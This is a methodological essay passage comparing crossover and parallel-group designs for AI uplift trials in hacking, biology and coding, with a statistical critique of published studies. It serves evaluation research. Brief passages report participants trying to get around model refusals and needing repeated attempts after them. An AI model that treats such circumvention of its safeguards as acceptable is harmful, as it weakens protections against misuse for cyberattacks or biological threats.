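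Frustration can carry over even when nobody loses access to the AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing company Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant throughout. In the first task, pairs wrote a plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Of the 62 pairs under these rules whose experience the researchers could classify, 23 never managed to meet. Only 71 of the 97 pairs under these rules produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group.

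The people who had struggled then received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others got ordinary technical training. Beliefs about AI improved more in the first group, particularly about exploring and experimenting with it. But that group had started the second task with beliefs 0.34 SD less favourable than the control group's, and the training effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for this. Farach and colleagues conclude that people were probably recovering from a frustrating first task.

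The experiment shows how a bad first session can create an apparent benefit in the second, although it wasn't a crossover between AI and no AI. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day may have contributed. The researchers hadn't asked about beliefs before the first task, so they couldn't tell how far those beliefs had fallen before they recovered. In a crossover, a chatbot that crashes all morning could similarly lower an expert's score in the unaided session that follows, making the chatbot look better than it was.

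### How much carryover can a crossover tolerate?

*A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* recommends two-session crossovers only when researchers already know that carryover is trivial. Few teams testing a new chatbot could know that. But a crossover with some carryover may still be more accurate than a parallel-group trial with the same number of people.

A crossover can detect whether there is any uplift even when there is a lot of carryover. Koner reports a rule that Willan and Pater derived in 1986. A crossover has more power than a parallel-group trial with one task each as long as the difference in carryover, divided by the true uplift, is smaller than 2 − √(2(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.5 this limit is 1, so the difference in carryover would have to be as large as the uplift before the crossover lost its power advantage. In the earlier example the ratio was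 only 0.4. The rule applies to carryover that hides an uplift, whereas carryover in the other direction creates false positives.

The size of the uplift is more vulnerable. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the average squared error of each design:

crossover: 2σ²(1−ρ)/N + (λ_A − λ_B)²/4

parallel-group, one task each: 4σ²/N

The two designs are equally accurate when (λ_A − λ_B)² = 8σ²(1+ρ)/N. At ρ = 0.5, a crossover with 24 experts is more accurate than a parallel-group trial of the same size unless the carryovers differ by more than 0.71 SD. With 200 people, that threshold falls to 0.24 SD, because a large parallel-group trial has little random error.

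Separate groups become the better choice when the difference in carryover exceeds one standard error of the carryover test. A difference of that size would produce a significant result at the 10% threshold only about 26% of the time, whatever the size of the trial.

Even a crossover that does better than separate groups on this measure can give a misleading confidence interval. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval would contain the true uplift if the two gaps that Liu and colleagues found with fractions were differences in carryover.

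| λ_A − λ_B | 24 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| −0.20 SD | 92% | 71% |
| −0.45 SD | 80% | 11% |

Like demand effects, carryover biases the estimate, and a larger trial only narrows the confidence interval around that biased estimate. A team with 200 participants could avoid carryover by splitting them into two parallel groups of 100 and giving each person one task. This design would have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.40 SD.

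## What happened when the same people worked in both conditions?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published at least four trials in which the same people worked with and without AI. Only one was a crossover, and its researchers analysed it as if every score had come from a different person. Of the other three, one used a fixed order, one alternated the conditions and one randomised individual tasks. In a follow-up to the trial that randomised tasks, many participants no longer wanted to do part of their work without AI, a problem that sample-size formulas don't account for.

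### Practice in a fixed order

In 2024, Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B made people better at hacking (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). The 62 participants were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Everyone spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, with encouragement to use Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed and timed each phase.

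| | Phases completed with the model | Time per phase with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either challenge. The figures are out of date because much stronger models have replaced Llama 3, but the design is still worth examining.

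Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices' 22% includes whatever they learned in the first hour, which could be a lot for someone who has never attacked a network. Wan and colleagues name this as a possible explanation, along with two that would make the model look worse. Some sessions overran into participants' meetings, which put those participants under more time pressure in the second hour. Some participants also hesitated to interrupt the model's answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output.

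That last reason is a small demand effect, and it may have taken up a good deal of their time. One answer reproduced in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, and at that rate thirty answers would take 18.5 minutes of the hour.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate uplift. If the correlation between each person's two scores (ρ) was 0.5, comparing those scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.50 SD among 31 novices. If ρ was 0.25, the uplift would have had to be 0.62 SD for the same chance of detection. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only large effects, but they give no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an uplift the data rule out. A non-significant result doesn't justify their conclusion that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

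Allowing for practice makes the result for experts a little more reassuring. Practice should have raised their scores in the second hour, when they had the model, yet they completed slightly fewer phases than in the first. That would be hard to reconcile with a large uplift, unless tiredness and the rush to meetings had cancelled it out.

Randomising the order would have balanced the effect of practice without adding participants. Carryover from the model would then have been possible, but novices probably learned less about hacking from an hour with a 2024 chatbot than from an hour of hacking.

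### A crossover analysed as separate groups

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied reverse engineering, in which an analyst works out what a program does without seeing its source code. Each of 24 experts and 24 novices analysed two programs written for the study. The study's website listed the programs in random order and switched on the AI features for one of them, chosen at random. Participants explained in writing how each program worked, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

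The main outcome was the "understanding rate", a participant's score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). Experts showed no significant gain. Basque and colleagues conclude that AI brings novices up to the level of experts and does not affect how quickly experts understand a program.

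These results come from comparing the 24 novice scores with AI to the 24 without it using tests for independent samples, which assume that the scores come from 48 different novices. The paper's justification is that a participant's condition on one program was independent of their condition on the other. The conditions can't have been independent, because everyone had AI on exactly one program, so the first assignment determined the second.

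The chosen test loses the main advantage of a crossover because it includes differences in skill between people in the estimated error. The table shows the size of this loss for 24 people at ρ = 0.5.

| | Comparing each person's two scores | Treating the scores as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable uplift | 0.57 SD | 0.74 SD |
| Chance of detecting an uplift of 0.5 SD | 69% | 37% |
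| Chance of a false positive | 5% | 0.6% |

At ρ = 0.25 the loss is smaller, and the chance of detecting an uplift of 0.5 SD falls from 52% to 40%.

The mistake makes the test too cautious, which undermines the negative result for experts but not the positive result for novices. An AI that helped experts by half a standard deviation could easily have produced the same data. The researchers could still check whether it helped by comparing each expert's two scores. The claim that novices with AI matched experts has a similar weakness. It rests on finding no significant difference between two groups of 24, and groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.81 standard deviations.

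The paper also gives two different rates for novices working without AI. The main result uses 0.04 points per minute, but a preliminary check on unaided work gives 0.06, which would mean that AI raised the novices' rate by only about a sixth. The check probably included aided work by mistake. Its average scores for unaided work, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match the averages over all of their explanations, with and without AI. The rate of 0.06 is also about halfway between 0.04 and the novices' rate with AI, 0.07. If the check did include aided work, 0.04 is correct and the near-doubling stands.

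Points per minute can rise, however, without any gain in understanding. Someone who stops after 20 minutes with two points has a higher rate (0.10) than someone who earns six points in 80 minutes (0.075). Participants chose when to stop, and they received the same $50 gift card however well they did. If the AI's summaries satisfied novices sooner and they stopped earlier, their rate could have risen even though they understood no more of the program. Reporting scores and times separately for each condition would show whether this happened.

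The two programs may not have been equally hard either. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty, but novices averaged 3.79 points on one program and 2.46 on the other. Random assignment balances this difference only on average. If 15 of the 24 novices had used AI on the easier program, AI would have appeared to raise scores by a third of a point even if it had no effect. Including the program in the statistical model would remove this error.

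### Do different tasks remove carryover?

Basque and colleagues argue that because their two programs were "vastly different", working on one did not influence work on the other. One program imitates a server and the other manages encrypted files, so participants could not reuse their first solution for the second task. This prevents facts about the task from carrying over, but other things can carry over too.

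Participants used the same analysis software for both programs, in the same browser window and without other tools that many of them would normally have had. They also had to write the same kind of explanation for each program. A novice who spent an hour learning the software would start the second program with an advantage, whatever that program did. If the advantage were the same in both orders, it would be an ordinary period effect. But it might differ, because a novice whose AI explained the code during that first hour might learn more about reading code, or less about using the software.

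The programs were also too similar to support the argument. The researchers matched them on size and complexity (26 functions each, with 427 and 461 lines of code) and put standard algorithms into both. In the post-study survey, most participants agreed that the two were similarly difficult. A novice who saw the AI recognise a standard algorithm in the first program could reasonably start looking for such algorithms in the second.

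Participants could take a break of any length between programs, but a break would not have made them forget what they had learned. With only 24 people in each skill group, a test for carryover would have had very little power. So the claim that nothing carried over is an assumption about the tasks, and a fairly optimistic one for novices.

### Repeated answers from ten people

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that combined crossover and parallel-group designs. Participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given difficult biology questions. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using several AI models and using only the internet.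 Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked in only one condition and typically did a single long task.

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

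The ten people who alternated supplied most of the answers. Their six sets contained 206 questions, and the published numbers of participants per question imply about 394 answers, or about 39 per person. (The total would be higher if those numbers are per condition.) Treating the answers as independent would make the result look too precise, as in the earlier example of eight experts and 1,600 tasks.

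Zhang and colleagues don't specify the statistical model behind the interval for the odds ratio. They describe models that allow for differences between participants, but only when analyzing what people wrote about the tasks. The published interval therefore may or may not account for differences between the ten participants.

Suppose that it leaves them out and, for simplicity, that the whole estimate comes from the ten. The table shows how the interval would widen if people differed in how much AI helped them.

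| Odds ratio for the middle two-thirds of people | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| 2.5 to 6.9 | 2.3 to 7.4 |
| 1.5 to 11.3 | 1.9 to 9.1 |

Even the widest interval is well above 1, the value for no uplift. The evidence that AI helped these novices is strong, but the size of the benefit to other novices is much less certain than one might expect from 394 answers.

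Alternation also makes carryover harder to deal with. After the first question, every unaided answer follows an aided one, and every aided answer follows an unaided one. In a two-session crossover, half the sessions come first and so contain no carryover. If carryover lasts for just one task, alternation doubles the bias. In the earlier example, a true uplift of 10 points appeared as 8 in a crossover; with alternation, it would appear as 6. The researchers can't measure this bias either, because nobody did two unaided tasks in a row. Choosing the condition for each question by coin toss would have produced such pairs.

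The trial also repeatedly reminded participants of the comparison. After an unaided task, they were invited to describe the obstacles that AI might have helped them overcome and to say what its most useful contribution would have been. One person wrote that the questions "would have been way easier with an LLM". Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress for half an hour, so someone who had just spent several minutes imagining how much easier the work would be with AI could give up early on the next unaided question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may have biased the results.

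The ten people who alternated between conditions did different tasks from the 47 in separate groups, so comparing their uplift can't isolate the effect of the design. Uplift varied widely by task even within the separate groups. On one programming task, they averaged 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. On a long virology task, they averaged 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, so AI gave no advantage. Everyone doing the virology task had received the key scientific paper in advance, which probably removed much of what AI could have contributed.

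### Randomising each task

METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools is the best-known example of task-level randomisation. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours per task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

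Before starting work, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The forecasts also made the estimate more precise. Becker and colleagues fitted the model

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The change in time caused by AI is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecast does the same job as a baseline task. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times would have put the slowdown at 34%.

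Assigning each task by a separate coin toss also protects against carryover better than a crossover or alternation does. After a task with AI, the next task is equally likely to be with or without AI, so if a developer learns something that helps equally with any later task, the benefit cancels out. This works less well if developers group their tasks by condition, which they could do because they received their assignments in batches and chose their own order. A developer might have done the unaided tasks in the morning and left the AI tasks for when they were tired. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

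An unusually thorough appendix to METR's study discusses several ways the experiment itself could have affected the results. The developers knew what METR was comparing, and several said that taking part had led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Those who reported experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who reported using it normally. The difference was too unclear to support a conclusion, but it matches the earlier worry that an expert given a chatbot will assume the task is to use it.

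The recruitment material said that METR wanted to learn how much AI speeds engineers up, and the developers themselves expected a speedup. If they had tried to please the researchers by confirming that expectation, they would have finished tasks faster with AI, not slower.

The developers mostly followed the rules. In 54 screen recordings of unaided tasks, the researchers found three uses of AI, at least one of them apparently accidental. Developers did not use AI in 16% of the 44 recordings where it was allowed. Both patterns made the conditions more alike. If AI affected only the tasks on which developers used it, this would have reduced the measured slowdown by about a fifth.

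Unfinished tasks don't explain the slowdown either. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with AI allowed, and those who finished everything still slowed down by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, mostly because a task had become too hard or irrelevant, and the researchers found no sign that the assigned condition was the reason. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so it may have encouraged some of them to do more than a task required, but that difference could be due to chance.

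The small number of developers is a more serious limit. Grouping tasks by developer when calculating standard errors gave intervals similar to the main analysis, but resampling the developers gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero. If the effect of AI varied between developers with a spread of about 20%, and the published interval left this out, an interval for similar developers in general would run from about 1% faster to 43% slower. The trial is good evidence that AI slowed these 16 people on these tasks, but weaker evidence about its effect on anyone else.

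In the *LessWrong* post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant accepts that AI probably did slow developers down on the selected tasks with the models of early 2025, but doubts that the study was "that clean or unambiguous" and warns against applying the result more widely.

### When participants refuse to work without AI

Becker and colleagues suspected that developers who relied heavily on AI might not volunteer for the 2025 trial, because they would have to do half their tasks without it. After the trial, one developer said they were unlikely to take part again for that reason, and the problem was much more severe in the next trial.

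METR started a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It had data on more than 800 tasks when it published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
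| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The results point towards a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

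Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 23%. The table shows what a perfectly run trial would find if the developer withheld some of those 40 tasks from it.

| Tasks with a large saving that the developer withholds | Tasks in the trial | Average saving |
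|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 23% |
| Half | 80 | 16% |
| All | 60 | 5% |

Each figure is correct for the tasks in the trial, but only the first describes the developer's work. The same bias arises at the level of people if those who benefit most from AI don't take part. A larger trial would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove demand effects or carryover. Unlike those effects, this bias can make the result misleading even if nobody behaves differently during the trial.

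Selection can also continue after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones take less time on average and AI looks less useful. The forecasts correct for this only as far as developers can predict which tasks will be hard.

METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how large. It attributes the change mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. But it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and a developer who would give up AI at the higher rate might refuse at the lower one. Because expectations and pay changed at the same time, the trial can't separate their effects.

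In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, TFD (2026) tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. If half the tasks and half the developers are missing, and the missing ones resemble the high end of the sample, the overall saving would be about 20%.

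TFD offers this as a rough illustration, using methods deliberately chosen to favour a large saving, but 20% isn't an upper limit. A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it saves 90% of the time, and analysing the tasks developers submitted can't reveal how many such tasks they withheld or how large those tasks were. The figures show that METR's worry is reasonable, because developers could partly predict which tasks AI would help with and had most reason to withhold those.

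METR also found that its time measurements were becoming less reliable. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. If a developer counts the whole wait, AI looks slower than it was. Others told METR that AI had changed which tasks they attempted, or that the quality of the finished work differed between conditions.

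Our team of 24 hacking experts would avoid part of this problem, because the team chooses the networks and no expert can withhold one. METR lists fixed tasks as one option for a redesign. But experts could still decline to take part, or leave before an unaided session. Assigning each person to one condition would not necessarily help, because METR expects that randomising developers instead of tasks would make it harder to recruit people who rely on AI. Half of them would have to work without it for the whole trial. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept a few unaided days.

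### METR's estimates without an unaided condition

To avoid the burden of having people work without AI, METR has tried methods that don't require it. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimates suggested that the staff worked about 1.5 to 13 times faster on these tasks with AI.

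These figures are not comparable with the 4% and 18% from the trial. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code, presumably because they expected it to help. The trial lost many such tasks, so selection skews the two samples in opposite directions. The transcript study also used a language model to estimate the unaided time, and nobody did the same work without AI to check the estimate.

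In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much more value they created with AI, and distinguished this from how much faster they worked. The two can differ when AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive display of their data that they would never have spent days building by hand. Counting all those days as time saved would overstate the benefit.

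A survey can include the people and tasks that the trial lost, but it relies on participants' judgement of how much AI helps them. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just completed dozens of hours of work in both conditions.

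## What do separate groups cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

Separate groups make estimates less precise. In three parallel-group trials of AI misuse published between 2024 and 2026, each with at least 100 participants, most differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant. Only one trial clearly ruled out an uplift as large as experts had forecast. Separate groups are still the better choice when people learn a lot in the first condition, or when participants are easy to find. With a couple of dozen experts, a crossover is usually more accurate even if it is somewhat biased.

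### Twenty-five people in each group

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of whether GPT-4 helped people find and write up information about biological threats. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the trial is a good example of what researchers can learn from groups of 25. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. It randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. Everyone did five written tasks in random order, and graders scored the answers out of 10.

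Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

The footnote probably refers to the experts. If so, a 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points at its widest. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but the interval doesn't justify "at most", because it includes a gain twice as large as the one observed. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody knew how large an increase would be dangerous, so there was no agreed threshold to check the interval against.

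With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.79 SD. Correcting for ten comparisons would raise the detectable uplift to 1.03 SD. If the same 50 experts had also done a second set of tasks in the other condition, the detectable uplift would have been 0.40 SD without the correction, assuming ρ = 0.5.

To prevent contamination, OpenAI told the control group that any use of generative AI, including AI search results, would lead to disqualification, and a proctor watched the experts' screens. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but they may sometimes have guessed, because answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer. OpenAI suggests that the extra length may also explain the gain in completeness, since people working from web pages don't always write down everything they find.

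The trial can't show that experts benefit more from AI than students do. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Writing a correct answer about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped novices with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of three of the five tasks.

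| | Internet only | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |

On the main outcome, five people succeeded without AI and four with it, a difference of one person. But the interval is still informative. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, and subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise of 15 points. Both figures are well outside the interval. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), also gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.

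The result is less reassuring as a ratio, because the same data are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. A rise of 6.9 points from a base of 6.6% would roughly double the number who succeed, and a government worried about rare but very harmful attacks might care about a doubling. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

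The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests some benefit short of full success. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at successive steps, and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues chose to pool the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

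Separate groups did not hide the hypothesis in this trial. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment, and half then had to work without the models, so everyone knew exactly what the trial was comparing.

There is little sign that the control group became demoralised. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 sessions. On a standard workload questionnaire, both groups rated their effort at about 5.7 in the first week, and in the last week people without AI reported slightly more effort (5.4 against 5.1). These results don't rule out demoralisation or rivalry, because self-rated effort is a rough guide to how hard people tried. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

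Hong and colleagues hid the group assignments from the assessors. Participants had code names, and two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work. Firewalls blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted using AI during the study, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change the conclusions. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, they would have reduced the measured uplift by only about 5%.

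The interval applies only to the models of mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as completing an early planning step of one task. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Better advice could therefore have helped many of the others.

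Results on computer-based tasks also suggest that participants did not fully use the models' knowledge. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

### Novice hackers with and without a chatbot

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a hacking trial for the British government's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) that 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three multi-step attacks on practice systems. Half had access to leading AI models.

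On the easiest attack, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5 points. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

An estimated gain of 18 points is hardly evidence of safety, and a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose each group had 39 novices, and 30% completed the attack without AI and 48% with it. The 95% interval would run from about −3 to 39 points, so AI could have no effect, or it could more than double the number of novices who succeed. A trial would need about 220 novices in total for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference.

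Separate groups give less precise estimates than a design in which everyone works in both conditions, as in Meta's earlier hacking trial. That trial's 31 novices were enough to detect an uplift as small as 0.50 SD, if the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions was ρ = 0.5. With 78 novices in separate groups, the smallest detectable uplift is 0.63 SD.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, although the difference was not significant either. Comparing only those who finish loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI enables weaker novices to finish, they will probably be slower than the strong ones who would have finished anyway, so the true speedup would be larger than the measured one.

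The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this to both basic skills and motivation to continue. Both matter when deciding whether to release a model, because a real novice attacker would get the same encouragement from a chatbot. But the measured difference between separate groups also includes any demoralisation in the control group, which a real attacker without AI would have no reason to feel.

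Refusals probably pushed the result the other way. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. These refusals are realistic for someone using a public chatbot, but they make the trial a poor guide to what the same models could do without safeguards.

The result was soon out of date for novices. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues found that newer AI agents could solve all the challenges in under an hour with little human guidance (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026).

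### Has anyone tested experts in the laboratory?

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts with physical laboratory work. OpenAI's experts only wrote answers, and the participants in the laboratory trials have been novices.

One of those trials was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned five employees to use an AI model and the internet, and five others to use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI completed the task, compared with one person without it. With groups of five, even four successes against none would barely have been significant at the 5% level.

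Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the AI, rather than rely on statistical significance. That is sensible for a pilot, which can reveal how AI helps or misleads people. It is much less useful for deciding whether an uplift is large enough to act on, because a detailed description of ten people doesn't show how a larger group would do.

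They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. The risk is a floor effect in both groups, as happened with RAND's harder attacks.

A member of the Hong trial team, writing for METR, expects expert trials to be substantially harder than novice ones because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and sensitive work needs closer supervision. The writer calls for researchers to start piloting such trials now.

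Other evidence about scientists at work can't fill this gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in *Scientific American*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Findings about how scientists use AI don't show what the same scientists would have achieved without it.

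### How much bias can a crossover afford?

A team testing experts will usually have to choose between a precise crossover with some bias and an imprecise parallel-group trial with less bias. The two designs can be compared by mean squared error (squared bias plus variance), which was used earlier to set the limit on carryover and applies to any kind of bias.

Let b_C be the total bias of the crossover, from carryover, demand effects and anything else, and let b_P be the bias of the parallel-group trial. With N people in either design and one task each in the parallel groups, the crossover is more accurate when

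b_C² − b_P² < 2σ²(1+ρ)/N

If the parallel-group trial is unbiased and ρ = 0.5, a crossover with 24 people can have a bias of up to 0.35 SD before its mean squared error exceeds that of a parallel-group trial of the same size. With 150 people, the limit is 0.14 SD. The table shows how this limit depends on ρ and on the parallel-group trial the team would run instead.

| Alternative to the crossover | ρ | Tolerable bias, 24 people | Tolerable bias, 150 people |
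|---|---|---|---|
| One task each | 0.25 | 0.32 SD | 0.13 SD |
| One task each | 0.5 | 0.35 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Two tasks each in the same condition | 0.25 | 0.20 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Two tasks each in the same condition | 0.5 | 0.29 SD | 0.12 SD |
| One task each, adjusted for a baseline task | 0.25 | 0.31 SD | 0.12 SD |
| One task each, adjusted for a baseline task | 0.5 | 0.29 SD | 0.12 SD |

Nobody has measured the bias of a crossover with experts, but earlier results suggest how large it could be. When researchers told online participants what result they expected, opposite messages moved the results 0.13 SD apart. The losses people suffered after an AI assistant was removed would bias a crossover by 0.10 or 0.22 SD. Each of these is below 0.35 SD, the bias above which separate groups become more accurate in a trial of 24 people. Adding 0.13 and 0.22 gives exactly 0.35 SD, so a crossover with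 both problems would be about as accurate as separate groups. With 150 people, the 0.22 SD bias alone would make separate groups more accurate.

A team can also start from the bias it expects and calculate the sample size above which separate groups are more accurate than a crossover. At ρ = 0.5, that threshold is 75 people for a bias of 0.2 SD, 300 for 0.1 SD and about 33 for 0.3 SD. With fewer people, the crossover is more accurate.

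The parallel-group trial may also be biased, for example by rivalry or demoralisation. If this bias were 0.2 SD, the crossover could have a bias of up to 0.41 SD with 24 people, or 0.24 SD with 150, and still be at least as accurate.

These figures assume that scores have the same spread with and without AI, that nobody drops out, and that the team can recruit the same number of people for either design. The last assumption favours the crossover, because each person in a crossover works twice. The calculation also assumes that the bias is known and doesn't depend on the size of the trial, though in practice a team can only guess at the bias. Finally, it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad.

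A crossover at the limit would also give a misleading confidence interval. At ρ = 0.5, its 95% interval would contain the true uplift only 59% of the time, however many people took part. To keep that figure at 90% or more, the bias would have to stay below about 0.13 SD with 24 people and 0.05 SD with 150. So a team that will report only a best estimate can tolerate much more bias than one whose readers will rely on the interval.

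### When a missed uplift is worse than a false alarm

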